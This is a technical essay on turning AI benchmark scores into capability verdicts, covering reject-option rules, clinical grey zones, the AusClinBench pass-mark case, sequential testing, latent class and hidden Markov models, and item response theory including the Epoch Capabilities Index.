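This approach comes from machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated reading worn or smudged characters as a problem of minimising expected loss, and let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1 and rejection has a loss of $c$, the machine rejects whenever the probability is between $c$ and $1-c$.

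The rule is difficult to apply because evaluators rarely know $P$. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to get in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives part of the answer, which is that evaluators don't need exact values because the verdict depends only on which of the three ranges $P$ falls in. In the example, the verdict is the same whether $P$ is 60% or 95%, but it changes between 8% and 12%, and I doubt that anybody can estimate the probability of a dangerous capability that finely.

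The undecided zone is also sensitive to the costs. Halving $d$ to 0.5 widens the zone to between 5% and 75%. If $d$ is above $MF/(M+F)$, which is 1.67 here, the zone vanishes and the evaluator should never wait. A fixed $d$ also assumes that waiting does no further harm, which is reasonable for a model that the developer hasn't released. If people are already using the model, a missed capability can do damage while the evaluators deliberate, so the cost of waiting rises with $P$.

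### Grey zones in medicine

Doctors faced the same problem long before AI evaluators did, because many diagnostic tests return a number, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood, and the numbers for sick and healthy people overlap. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a rule close to the cost rule, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only between the two.

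Coste and Pouchot proposed a "grey zone" for test results in *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* (2003). Its width depends on how far apart the averages of the sick and healthy groups are, how much results vary, and how much risk of error the situation allows. Landsheer's *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (2018) describes how they applied it to a blood test for iron deficiency in children. They wanted at most a 0.1% chance that a child with a negative result had the deficiency, and at least a 70% chance that a child with a positive result did. Those requirements put 88% of the children in the grey zone.

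Landsheer compared three methods on a blood marker for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. The first sets its cut-offs so that the test misses 5% of carriers and wrongly flags 5% of non-carriers. The second, the grey zone method, requires 95% certainty after the test in this comparison. The third, Landsheer's own, sets aside only the scores near the one at which carriers and non-carriers are equally common.

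| Method | Undecided | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| 5% error cut-offs | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Grey zone | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Landsheer's interval | 20% | 68% | 12% |

All three reduce the number of wrong verdicts, but they also give up many right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided cases. A doctor can often repeat the test, order a better one, or watch how the disease develops. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, has cleared a blood test for signs of Alzheimer's disease that returns "indeterminate" for some patients. In a study of 499 people with cognitive problems, fewer than 20% got that result. Brain scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones. An indeterminate result is tolerable here because doctors can use those other tests, whereas AI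 evaluators often have nothing comparable.

An undecided zone can also make a test look better than it is if researchers drop the undecided cases from their statistics. Landsheer cites a review of 120 studies of a heart scan, 109 of which included results that nobody could evaluate. Only 26 gave enough detail to count these results separately, and those studies variously treated them as positive, negative, errors or missing. But Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test as simply positive or negative when it returns a range of values leads doctors to test too little.

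### A verdict that changed: AusClinBench

*AusClinBench* applied the interval rule to real models to test whether the leading one fails or clears a 90% mark on Australian clinical policy. Its author, the Australian general practitioner Daniel Epstein, fixed the rule on 10 July 2026, before running any model. His software labels the result PROCEED if the leader's whole interval is below the mark, KILL if it is above, and UNDERPOWERED if the interval contains the mark. PROCEED and KILL refer to the project, which would have little reason to continue if models already knew the policy. UNDERPOWERED means that the benchmark needs more items.

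In July the leader's whole interval was below 90%, so the verdict was that the best models measurably failed. In September Epstein added fifteen models, and on the October scoring OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 items right (92.7%). Its interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes 90%, so the verdict is now undecided. Epstein had also repaired some items, but most of the change came from the new models. On the October scoring, the interval of the best July model, Claude Fable 5, still ends below 90%, at 87.8%.

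Epstein had meanwhile raised the mark from 90% to 95% on 7 September, after seeing that month's results. The stated clinical reason was that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. With 137 items, scores from 117 to 130 are undecided at a mark of 90%, and scores from 126 to 135 at 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro's score of 127 is undecided at either mark, so the change did not produce that verdict. It did affect how the next few items could alter the verdict, because the model went from being four right answers short of "clears" to being two wrong answers away from "fails".

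Those two answers could come from mistakes in the answer keys. Epstein wrote every key alone, and two independent reviewers have yet to check them. If two of the leader's "right" answers turned out to be wrong, its interval would run from 85.3% to 94.9% and the verdict would be failure. One key, on how long to continue treatment after rheumatic fever, has already been corrected because it followed a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced. The correction raised GPT-6 Astra Pro's score from 126 to 127. Epstein applied the pass rule by hand because the software gives no verdict while any result is missing, and 38 of 7,952 are.

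The leader's score is also the highest of 28 noisy scores, so it is likely to be partly luck. If all 28 models had a true success rate of 90% and independent errors, the highest score would average about 95%. The actual upward bias in the leader's score is probably much smaller, because only GPT-6 Astra, at 92.0%, came close, and the expected bias for two equally good models is at most a little over one point. Still, one point is about one and a half items, and a difference of two items would change the verdict.

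Epstein estimates that if the score stayed at 92.7%, about 350 items would be enough to put the whole interval below 95%. By the formula above, putting the whole interval above the original 90% mark would take about 475. Writing that many would take time, and a new model might well be leading by the time they were ready.

To Epstein's credit, the paper discloses nearly all of these weaknesses, including a financial one. A verdict of failure would continue the project, and Epstein runs a consultancy that could sell advice on clinical AI. Raising the mark made that verdict easier to reach. None of this shows that the clinical reason was insincere, but readers can check when the mark was raised but not why. The simplest protection is to keep the mark fixed once results are in, or to report the verdict at both marks, as Epstein did.

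Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, kept their pass mark when a result narrowly missed it. They used a text-matching rule to classify models' replies and checked it against a second reader, having set a minimum of 85% agreement beforehand. When the reader also had to match the numbers quoted, the rule and the reader agreed on 32 of 38 replies in one class, or 84%. One more match would have been enough. Yang and Wang reported the shortfall and called the support for their classification partial. Under the interval rule, the verdict would have been "undecided" because the Wilson interval, 70% to 93%, includes 85%, but they hadn't chosen that rule.

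### The problem with looking again

After an undecided verdict, an evaluator may add items and check again, but repeated checks make ordinary intervals less reliable. A 95% interval misses the true success rate 5% of the time at a single planned check, and each further check adds another chance to miss. For evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one miss is about 8% with two, 14% with five and 19% with ten. An evaluator who keeps adding items until the interval excludes the pass mark will eventually get a verdict even for a model whose true success rate equals the mark. *AusClinBench* has this problem, as Epstein acknowledges, because its rule calls for more items without limiting how many.

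*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends replacing the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with 95% probability. The evaluator can then stop at any time, for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, which divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible checks. After $n$ items, the interval extends on either side of the score by

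$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The shares $\delta_n$ shrink fast enough that they add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many checks. With $\delta = 0.05$, the interval extends 26 points each way after 100 items and 9.5 points after 1,000. The ordinary interval for a score near 80% extends about 8 points each way after 100 items. More refined sequences are narrower, but this one shows clearly that unlimited checking requires a wider interval. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with the interval rule. Its method samples a model's answers until the interval for the model's rate of false statements lies entirely on one side of a limit.

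A few planned checks widen the undecided zone much less. Suppose the developer of versions A, B and C commits to at most five checks, after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 items, using 99% intervals. The chance that any interval misses the true score is then at most five times 1%, or 5%. At the first check, scores from 70% to 90% are undecided, compared with 73% to 87% for the 95% interval. At the last check, only scores between about 75.4% and 84.6% are undecided.

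Wald's test needs no such correction, because its bounds already allow for a check after every item. A model at 75% has at most a 1 in 19 chance of reaching the upper bound, however long the test runs. This limit holds only if each item is new and unrelated to the others, so reruns of the same 100 don't count.

Stopping early helps most when few models are near the boundary. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used stored results from 395 language models to determine which belonged in the top three on MMLU. Most were far from the top three, and certifying whether each of the 395 belonged took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Doing the same for only the twenty highest-scoring models took 31% of the full evaluation for those twenty.

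### Delay and deadlines

Even with the errors under control, a developer can use "undecided" to put off an unwelcome answer. Whenever the results point towards "present", a developer that wants to release a model could ask for one more round of testing and release it in the meantime. The cost rule discourages this to some extent, because each round of waiting adds to the cost. In the example above, waiting is worthwhile at a cost of 1, but a developer that expects to wait two rounds should count a cost of 2, which is over the limit of 1.67, and so should decide now. This only works if whoever applies the rule is honest about how long the wait will be.

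A maximum number of items is a firmer safeguard. Wald's test will eventually reach a bound, but Eggen considers a maximum length "absolutely necessary" in educational testing, and *Computerized classification testing in more than two categories using stochastic curtailment* (2009) reports that users typically set one. With the bounds used here, between a fifth and a quarter of tests on a model near 80% would still be running after 200 items. The evaluator can also stop sooner if the remaining items are unlikely to change the outcome. Eggen cites a simulation in which this reduced the number of items by 20% without losing accuracy.

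When the items run out or a release date arrives, the verdict can remain "undecided", but the developer must still either add precautions or not. It is best to decide in advance, along with the pass mark, how to treat an "undecided" verdict, because this default will settle a large share of close cases. Some AI developers treat "undecided" as "present" for dangerous capabilities. On the 100-item test, this has the same effect as lowering the pass mark from 80 to 73. A model at 82% would then go without precautions only about 1% of the time, but one at 75% would get needless precautions 72% of the time. Treating "undecided" as "absent" has the same effect as raising the mark to 88, and a model at 85% would then go without precautions three times out of four.

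The losses from a miss ($M$) and a false alarm ($F$) can also guide the choice of default. If the evaluator can't wait, "absent" and "present" have equal expected losses when the probability that the capability is present is $P = F/(M+F)$. With $M = 10$ and $F = 2$, that probability is one in six. An evaluator at a deadline who thinks the capability is 40% likely should therefore act as if it were present, even though it is more likely to be absent.

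## How does a two-state model turn a score into a probability?

To apply the cost rule, an evaluator needs the probability that a capability is present. This can be calculated from the score and three assumptions: how often a model with the capability gets an item right, how often a model without it does, and how likely the capability was before the test. The simplest approach, the two-state model, treats the capability as either present or absent and the result on each item as noisy evidence of which.

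### Slip and guess

The two-state model is a latent class model. Such models sort test-takers into a few unobserved classes and assume that results on different items are independent within each class. If people who get one item right also tend to get another right, in such a model this can only be because some test-takers belong to a class that does better on both.

Educational testers use latent class models to judge which skills a pupil has mastered. A common one is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give its formula for the chance of a right answer to item $j$:

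$$P(\text{right}) = (1-s_j)^{\eta}\; g_j^{\,1-\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 if the test-taker has every skill that the item requires, and 0 otherwise. Because of this "and" gate, someone with two of three required skills is no more likely to pass than someone with none. The slip $s_j$ is the chance of failing the item despite having all the required skills, and the guess $g_j$ is the chance of passing it without having them all. The Q-matrix, a table of ones and zeros, records which items require which skills.

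For a test of a single capability, the formula reduces to $1-s_j$ if the capability is present and $g_j$ if it is absent. Suppose that on every item of the 100-item test, a model with the capability has an 85% chance of success and a model without it has a 70% chance. The slip is 15% and the guess is 70%. The name "guess" is slightly misleading here, since a model without the capability may solve most of these items by simpler means instead of guessing.

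### From a score to a probability

Version B got 79 items right and 21 wrong. The chance of that exact pattern is $0.85^{79} \times 0.15^{21}$ if the capability is present and $0.70^{79} \times 0.30^{21}$ if it is absent. Both numbers are tiny, but only their ratio matters. It comes to 2.2, so B's results are 2.2 times as likely with the capability as without it. If the items have different slips and guesses, this likelihood ratio is

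$$\text{LR} = \prod_j \left(\frac{1-s_j}{g_j}\right)^{x_j}\left(\frac{s_j}{1-g_j}\right)^{1-x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Bayes' rule then combines the ratio with the prior, the probability that the evaluator gave to "present" before the test. It is easiest to write with odds, which are the probability of "present" divided by the probability of "absent":

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{LR}$$

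With an even prior, the odds before the test are 1, so B's odds after it are 2.2 and its probability is $2.2/3.2 = 0.69$. The table shows the same calculation for all three versions and two other priors.

| Version | Score | Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| B | 79 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| C | 83 | 76 | 0.89 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

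The prior has little effect on the conclusion about version C, but it largely determines the conclusion about version B. After seeing a score of 79, an evaluator who had thought the capability unlikely would still think so, while one who had thought it likely would be nearly certain of it.

*Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory* (Rudner, 2009) works through a similar reversal with three test items. Masters of the subject have a 60%, 80% and 60% chance of getting them right, and non-masters have a 30%, 60% and 50% chance. An examinee gets the first two right and the third wrong, which is about 2.1 times as likely for a master as for a non-master. Going by the answers alone, the examinee is probably a master. But only 20% of examinees are masters, which lowers the probability that this one is a master to about 35%.

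Rudner could take the 20% prior from earlier exams. For a new AI model, the prior is often a matter of judgment, so some evaluators are reluctant to state one. But using a pass mark doesn't avoid that judgment. With these slip and guess rates, a score of 80 gives a 50% probability that the capability is present if the prior is about 16%. So an evaluator who classifies the capability as present at scores of 80 or above, and considers both errors equally bad, is acting as if the prior were about 16%. With a 50% prior, the verdict would change between 78 and 79.

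Evaluators who disagree about the prior can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is worth publishing separately. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to measure the evidence from tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. One example compares two possible rates of harmful output, 0.1% and 0.05% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%. Kaur also shows that an attack's high success rate means little by itself, because an attack that works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, whether it succeeds or fails.

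A capability test's total score also loses useful information if the evaluator knows which items depend on the capability. Suppose half of the 100 items don't require it, and any model gets 95% of those right, while on the other half the rates are 75% with the capability and 45% without. The averages are still 85% and 70%, but only the second half provides evidence about the capability. A model that gets 49 and 30 right in the two halves scores 79, and from an even prior its probability of having the capability is 0.39. A model that gets 46 and 33 right also scores 79, but its probability is 0.97.

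### Why 0.99 is too confident

The log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, changes in the same way as the tally in Wald's test. With these rates, each right answer adds 0.19 and each wrong answer subtracts 0.69. Changing one wrong answer to a right one therefore adds 0.89, which multiplies the odds by 2.4. Version C got only four more items right than version B, but its odds are about 35 times as high.

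These steps are too large if the items are related. As an extreme case, suppose the test contained only 25 different items, each repeated four times, and a model always gave the same answer to the same item. The two-state model would count every piece of evidence four times. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by four. For version C, the logarithm falls from 4.33 to 1.08, and the probability from an even prior falls from 0.99 to 0.75. The probabilities for A and B become 0.38 and 0.55.

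In less extreme cases, a reasonable approximation is to divide by the factor by which related items inflate the score's variance. A factor of four is high but plausible, since it was about 3.5 for Miller's maths problems in ten languages. In the earlier example with groups of five items, it was 2.2, which would give version C a probability of 0.88.

Rudner is not very concerned about related items, citing work on text classification in which strong dependence inflated the probabilities but had little effect on the verdicts. With an even prior, the verdicts on the three versions don't change either, because the correction leaves each probability on the same side of 50%. With a prior of 0.1, however, dividing the log-likelihood ratio by four lowers version C's probability from 0.89 to 0.25, which reverses the verdict. The exact strength of the evidence matters more here because the evidence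 has to overcome a low prior.

The two-state model is also overconfident because it allows only two success rates. The 95% interval for version C ran from 74.5 to 89.1, which left C undecided. But 85% is the only rate in that range that the two-state model allows, and C's score of 83 is much closer to 85 than to 70, so C looks almost certain to have the capability. Even an AI model with a true success rate of 78%, about midway between 70% and 85%, would get a probability above 95% or below 5% on about four in ten 100-item tests. Such confidence is justified only if AI models fall into two groups.

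### Fitting DINA to thousands of language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to results on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They started with 4,491 language models and 1,324 problems from a public leaderboard. After removing models and problems with fewer than 5% correct answers, they were left with 2,765 models and 903 problems.

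Nobody had labelled the problems by skill or knew which models had which skills, so the method had to estimate everything together. Liu and colleagues first used a language model to turn each problem and its solution into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and grouped the problems into 28 clusters, each standing for a skill. Their program then repeatedly updated, in turn, the skills of each model, the skills required by each problem, and the slips and guesses. To update a model's skill, the program added up log-likelihood ratios over the problems that require that skill, much as in the calculation for version B.

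The average guess rate was 15% and the average slip rate was 53%. The paper's notation leaves some doubt about whether 53% is the chance that a model with the required skills fails or succeeds, but problems with higher slip values had lower scores, which fits a chance of failing. Either way, a model with every required skill failed about half the time. In school tests, slip and guess rates rarely exceed 30%.

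Because these problems are hard, a right answer is more informative than a wrong one. With the average rates, a right answer multiplies the odds by about 3 and a wrong answer multiplies them by about 0.6. On the invented 100-item test, a wrong answer shifts the odds more, since it halves them while a right answer multiplies them by 1.2.

Ranking models by average mastery adds little to ranking them by their share of right answers, since the rank correlation between the two was 0.96. The breakdown by skill is more useful. DeepSeek models, for example, had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations.

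Those profiles contain many verdicts, so even a low error rate per skill can leave many profiles with at least one error. Liu and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 items, 30 skills, and slip and guess rates of 30%. The method classified about 98% of individual skills correctly, but it got all 30 right for only about 60% of the simulated models. With 2,000 items, it got all 30 right for more than 90% of them.

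In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts define the skills instead. They wrote 210 accountancy questions, three for each of 70 concepts, and tested 30 language models. Their method gives each model a graded proficiency, which seems wise with so few questions per concept. If slip and guess were both 20%, two right answers out of three would mean odds of 4 to 1 in favour of mastery, and one right answer would mean 4 to 1 against.

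### From one version to the next

So far, each version has started from the same prior, as if nobody had tested its predecessor. A hidden Markov model connects them. It keeps the two states and adds a chance $a$ of gaining the capability at each release and a chance $b$ of losing it. The state of a new version depends on the state of the version just before it, and on nothing earlier. If $p$ is the probability that the last version had the capability, then before any test of the new one the probability is

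$$p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

The evaluator uses this as the prior and applies Bayes' rule as before. Suppose the chance of a gain is 0.3 and the chance of a loss is zero. Version A has no predecessor, so it starts from an even prior and ends at 0.13. For version B, the prior is $0.13 + 0.87 \times 0.3 = 0.39$, and so on:

| Version | Before its test | After its test | With an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
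| A | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Version A's weak result lowers the probability that B has the capability from 0.69 to 0.59. C's later score then raises B's probability to 0.82 and A's to 0.28, because if C has the capability and no version can lose it, it may well have arrived earlier. A developer might therefore find that a version it has already released probably had the capability after all.

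Some of the apparent evidence from other models' scores comes from the assumption that models gain capabilities and never lose them. Under this assumption, the probability would rise from 0.50 for A to 0.65 for B and 0.76 for C without any testing. The assumption matters more when the evidence is weak. Dividing the log-likelihood ratios by four to allow for related items changes the three probabilities to 0.38, 0.62 and 0.89. With these weaker ratios, C's score alone would give only 0.75 from an even prior. The two earlier scores, taken together, do not favour the capability, so the increase to 0.89 comes from the assumption.

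The hidden Markov model also assumes that the three scores are independent once the states are known. That isn't quite true if all three versions were tested on the same 100 items. An unusually easy set would raise all three scores, and the model would treat this single piece of luck as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Pupils, conversations and AI versions

Tutoring software has long used this kind of model to decide when a pupil is ready for a new topic. In *A Statistical Framework for Dynamic Cognitive Diagnosis in Digital Learning Environments*, Ma, Ushakova and colleagues (2025) added probabilities of gaining and losing skills to the DINA model and applied the result to 263 children using a reading game. They used six results per child from the start of each of two school years, three on decoding written words and three on vocabulary. More than a third of the children who had neither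 skill in the first year had at least one in the second.

Ma and colleagues assumed in their model that no child lost a skill, because they argue that children rarely unlearn reading skills within a short time. In the first year each item depended on a single skill, as the game's designers intended, but by the second year four of the six items appeared to require both skills. A change in results over time can therefore come from the items as well as the learners.

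No published work seems to have used a hidden Markov model to decide whether successive versions of an AI model have a capability. The nearest examples follow a hidden state within one system. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of tasks in continuous conversations, so that earlier answers could affect later ones. The hidden state is the condition of the conversation, which can change from task to task. Allowing for several states improved predictions for Claude on reading questions and for GPT-5.2 on coding. The results suggest that treating the tasks as independent may make a model's reliability look more certain than it is.

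Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI system in use and estimates hidden levels of risk from its data, its hardware and the model itself. It updates these estimates when the AI system behaves unexpectedly. This is closer in purpose to a verdict on dangerous capabilities, but it produces a continuous measure of risk and doesn't classify each new version as having or lacking a capability.

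### When earlier versions mislead

Borrowing from earlier versions works if the next release resembles the previous ones. A new training method can break that pattern. Version B's probability depends heavily on the assumed chance of a gain:

| Chance of gaining the capability | Probability for version B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 |

The scores are 76 and 79 in every row. At zero, the model assumes all versions share one state, so A's 76 counts as much as direct evidence about B. At 0.9, A's result hardly matters. A developer that has just changed how it trains its models can't take the right value from past releases.

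*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes another way of using results from older models, for studies of how much AI helps people to do harm, which can take months. Researchers would train a statistical model on the existing results and use it to predict the outcome for a new version from its scores on cheap benchmarks. They would run new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a preset limit. The proposal covers minor new versions, where the relation between benchmark scores and harm has had less chance to change.

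Assuming that no capability is ever lost can cause larger errors. Suppose one version scores 88, which makes it almost certain to have the capability, and the next scores 70, the mean score for versions without it in the two-state model. If losses are impossible, the second version still has a 0.87 probability of having the capability. With a 1% chance of loss, the probability falls to 0.07, and with a 10% chance it falls below 0.01. It is therefore safer to allow for some chance of loss, even if loss seems unlikely.

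AI models may lose skills when developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous material from their training data, or improve one area at the expense of another. In Liu and colleagues' data, average mastery rose with newer generations in most model families, but not in Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA-2 models averaged 28.5% right answers, compared with 12% to 16% for three later generations. I would not read this as proof that Meta's own models lost mathematical skills, because each average covers all the models in the data built on that generation. Removing models with less than 5% right answers may also have favoured LLaMA-2 by excluding the weakest models built on it.

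### Where the rates and labels come from

All of these probabilities depend on the rates of 85% and 70%. Rudner suggests estimating such rates from a pilot test on people whose status is already known. For AI, this means finding reference models that clearly have the capability and others that clearly lack it. A small change in the rates can change how a model is classified. If models without the capability get 75% of items right instead of 70%, the rates are those used earlier for Wald's test. From an even prior, A's probability then falls to 0.06, B's to 0.30 and C's to 0.85, so B goes from probably having the capability to probably lacking it.

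If no model has yet shown a dangerous capability, evaluators have no capable reference models from which to measure the slip. Human experts could take the test instead, but they may fail different items from an AI model with the same ability. Estimating everything together, as Liu and colleagues did, requires many models in both states, so it doesn't help here.

*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses less information about its reference models, because it needs only their measured success rates. Six language models answered 50 questions ten times each, and the method calculated where a new model ranked among them. It placed DeepSeek-R1 between OpenAI's o3-mini-high and o1, and 20 questions were enough to give the same position, though with less certainty. However, a position between two other models doesn't show whether any of them has the capability.

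The chance of a gain is even harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues had data on 263 children, while a developer may have only a handful of versions. If a capability can't be lost, one line of versions contains at most one gain. Suppose we knew that the first three versions in another line lacked a capability and the fourth had it, which is one gain in three opportunities. If all values were equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval for the chance of a gain would still run from 7% to 81%. Over that range, version B's probability goes from 0.34 to 0.92. Combining several developers' models would provide more data, but this would help only if their chances of a gain are similar.

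Finally, someone has to interpret the two states. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden states have no predefined meaning, and that choosing three states because they predict well doesn't establish that three is the true number. Liu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, summarise the skill behind each cluster of problems, and checked its summaries against keywords. The fitting then moved some problems to different skills. One problem was first assigned to complex numbers, probably because $r^3 = 1$ appears in its solution, but the results suggested that it required solving equations and finding the range of a function.

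For dangerous capabilities, the label usually implies more than the test items measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that might help an amateur build a biological weapon. Evaluators can't try that out, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. If version C took such a test, a probability of 0.99 would mean only that version C almost certainly belongs with the models that get 85% of the questions right, not that it could help an amateur build a weapon.

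## Is a capability present or absent, or a matter of degree?

The two-state model puts each AI model in one of two groups, and "present" means that it belongs to the better one. But ability might rise gradually, with many models in between, and then "present" only means that a model's ability is above a chosen cut. A single version's score often fits both descriptions, even when they lead to different verdicts.

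### Ability on a scale

The standard graded approach is item response theory (IRT), a family of models that, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, locate a person on a continuum that nobody can observe directly. A common version gives the chance of a right answer to item $j$ as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a_j$ is a slope that sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. With a slope of 1, the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. If all items have the same slope, this is the Rasch model that Buran and Čadek extended.

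Suppose all 100 items in the running example have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A true success rate of 80% then corresponds to an ability of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, which becomes the cut. The verdict depends on the probability that a version's ability is above this cut. The results below assume that the evaluator considered every true success rate equally plausible before the test.

| Version | Score | Estimated ability | Probability above the cut | Two-state model, even prior |
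|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| B | 79 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| C | 83 | 1.59 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The two models give similar results for version A but not for B or C. Part of the difference for B comes from the two-state model's rates of 70% and 85%, which put the even-odds point between 78 and 79 instead of at 80. The difference for C is mostly due to the two-state model's assumption that no AI model has a true success rate of, say, 79%.

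More testing can make the disagreement worse. If version B got 790 out of 1,000 items right, the graded model would lower its probability from 0.36 to 0.21. The two-state model would raise it from 0.69 to over 0.999, because 79% still fits 85% slightly better than 70%, and the evidence is ten times as strong.

IRT also helps evaluators choose items, because an item provides the most information about models that have about an even chance of solving it. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions all have similar difficulty is very sensitive in a narrow range, while one with varied difficulties covers a wider range but gives noisier results at each level. For example, with 100 items of difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.20 for a model of ability 0 and 0.47 for a model of ability 3. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly from −4 to 4, the standard errors are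 0.29 and 0.33.

A test with a single pass mark doesn't need the wide range of item difficulty that a leaderboard does. A test of 64 harder items with a pass mark of 50% would measure ability near that mark as precisely as 100 items do with a pass mark of 80%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Model $m$'s expected score on benchmark $b$ is

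$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No benchmark has to cover every model, because models that took several benchmarks link them together.

Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A pass mark of 80% on WinoGrande corresponds to a capability of 1.39, almost the same as Claude 2.0's (1.40). However, the simple formula ignores guessing,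 which would get half of WinoGrande's two-option questions right.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150 on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has a value of about 142, which Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* pairs with 78% on a mock maths competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder maths test. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would pass the first test and fail the second, though its ability is the same in both cases.

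Using the index to judge a particular capability would be risky, because it assumes that one number can summarize everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and show where it fails. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a starker contrast between people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many AI models do the reverse. A single number can't place people above models on one kind of test and below them on the other, so that version of the index scores four skills.

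It also calculates the uncertainty of each ability, which an evaluator needs to say how likely a model is to be above a cut. The error bars in the original paper show how far a model's capability can move before the overall fit gets 5% worse, so they aren't confidence intervals. *Frontier Lag* notes that the index also uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings, which tends to be too high.

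### Partial mastery

There are also models between the two extremes. In the DINA model of the previous section, a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2021), in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, replace this with a mastery score $d$ between 0 and 1. With a single skill, the chance of a right answer is

$$d(1-s) + (1-d)g$$

where $s$ and $g$ are the slip and guess as before. One interpretation is that a test-taker with a mastery of 0.6 applies the skill on 60% of items and gets by without it on the rest. With a slip of 15% and a guess of 70%, the scores of versions A, B and C imply masteries of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.87, and the pass mark of 80 corresponds to 0.67. If every mastery score is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary two-state model.

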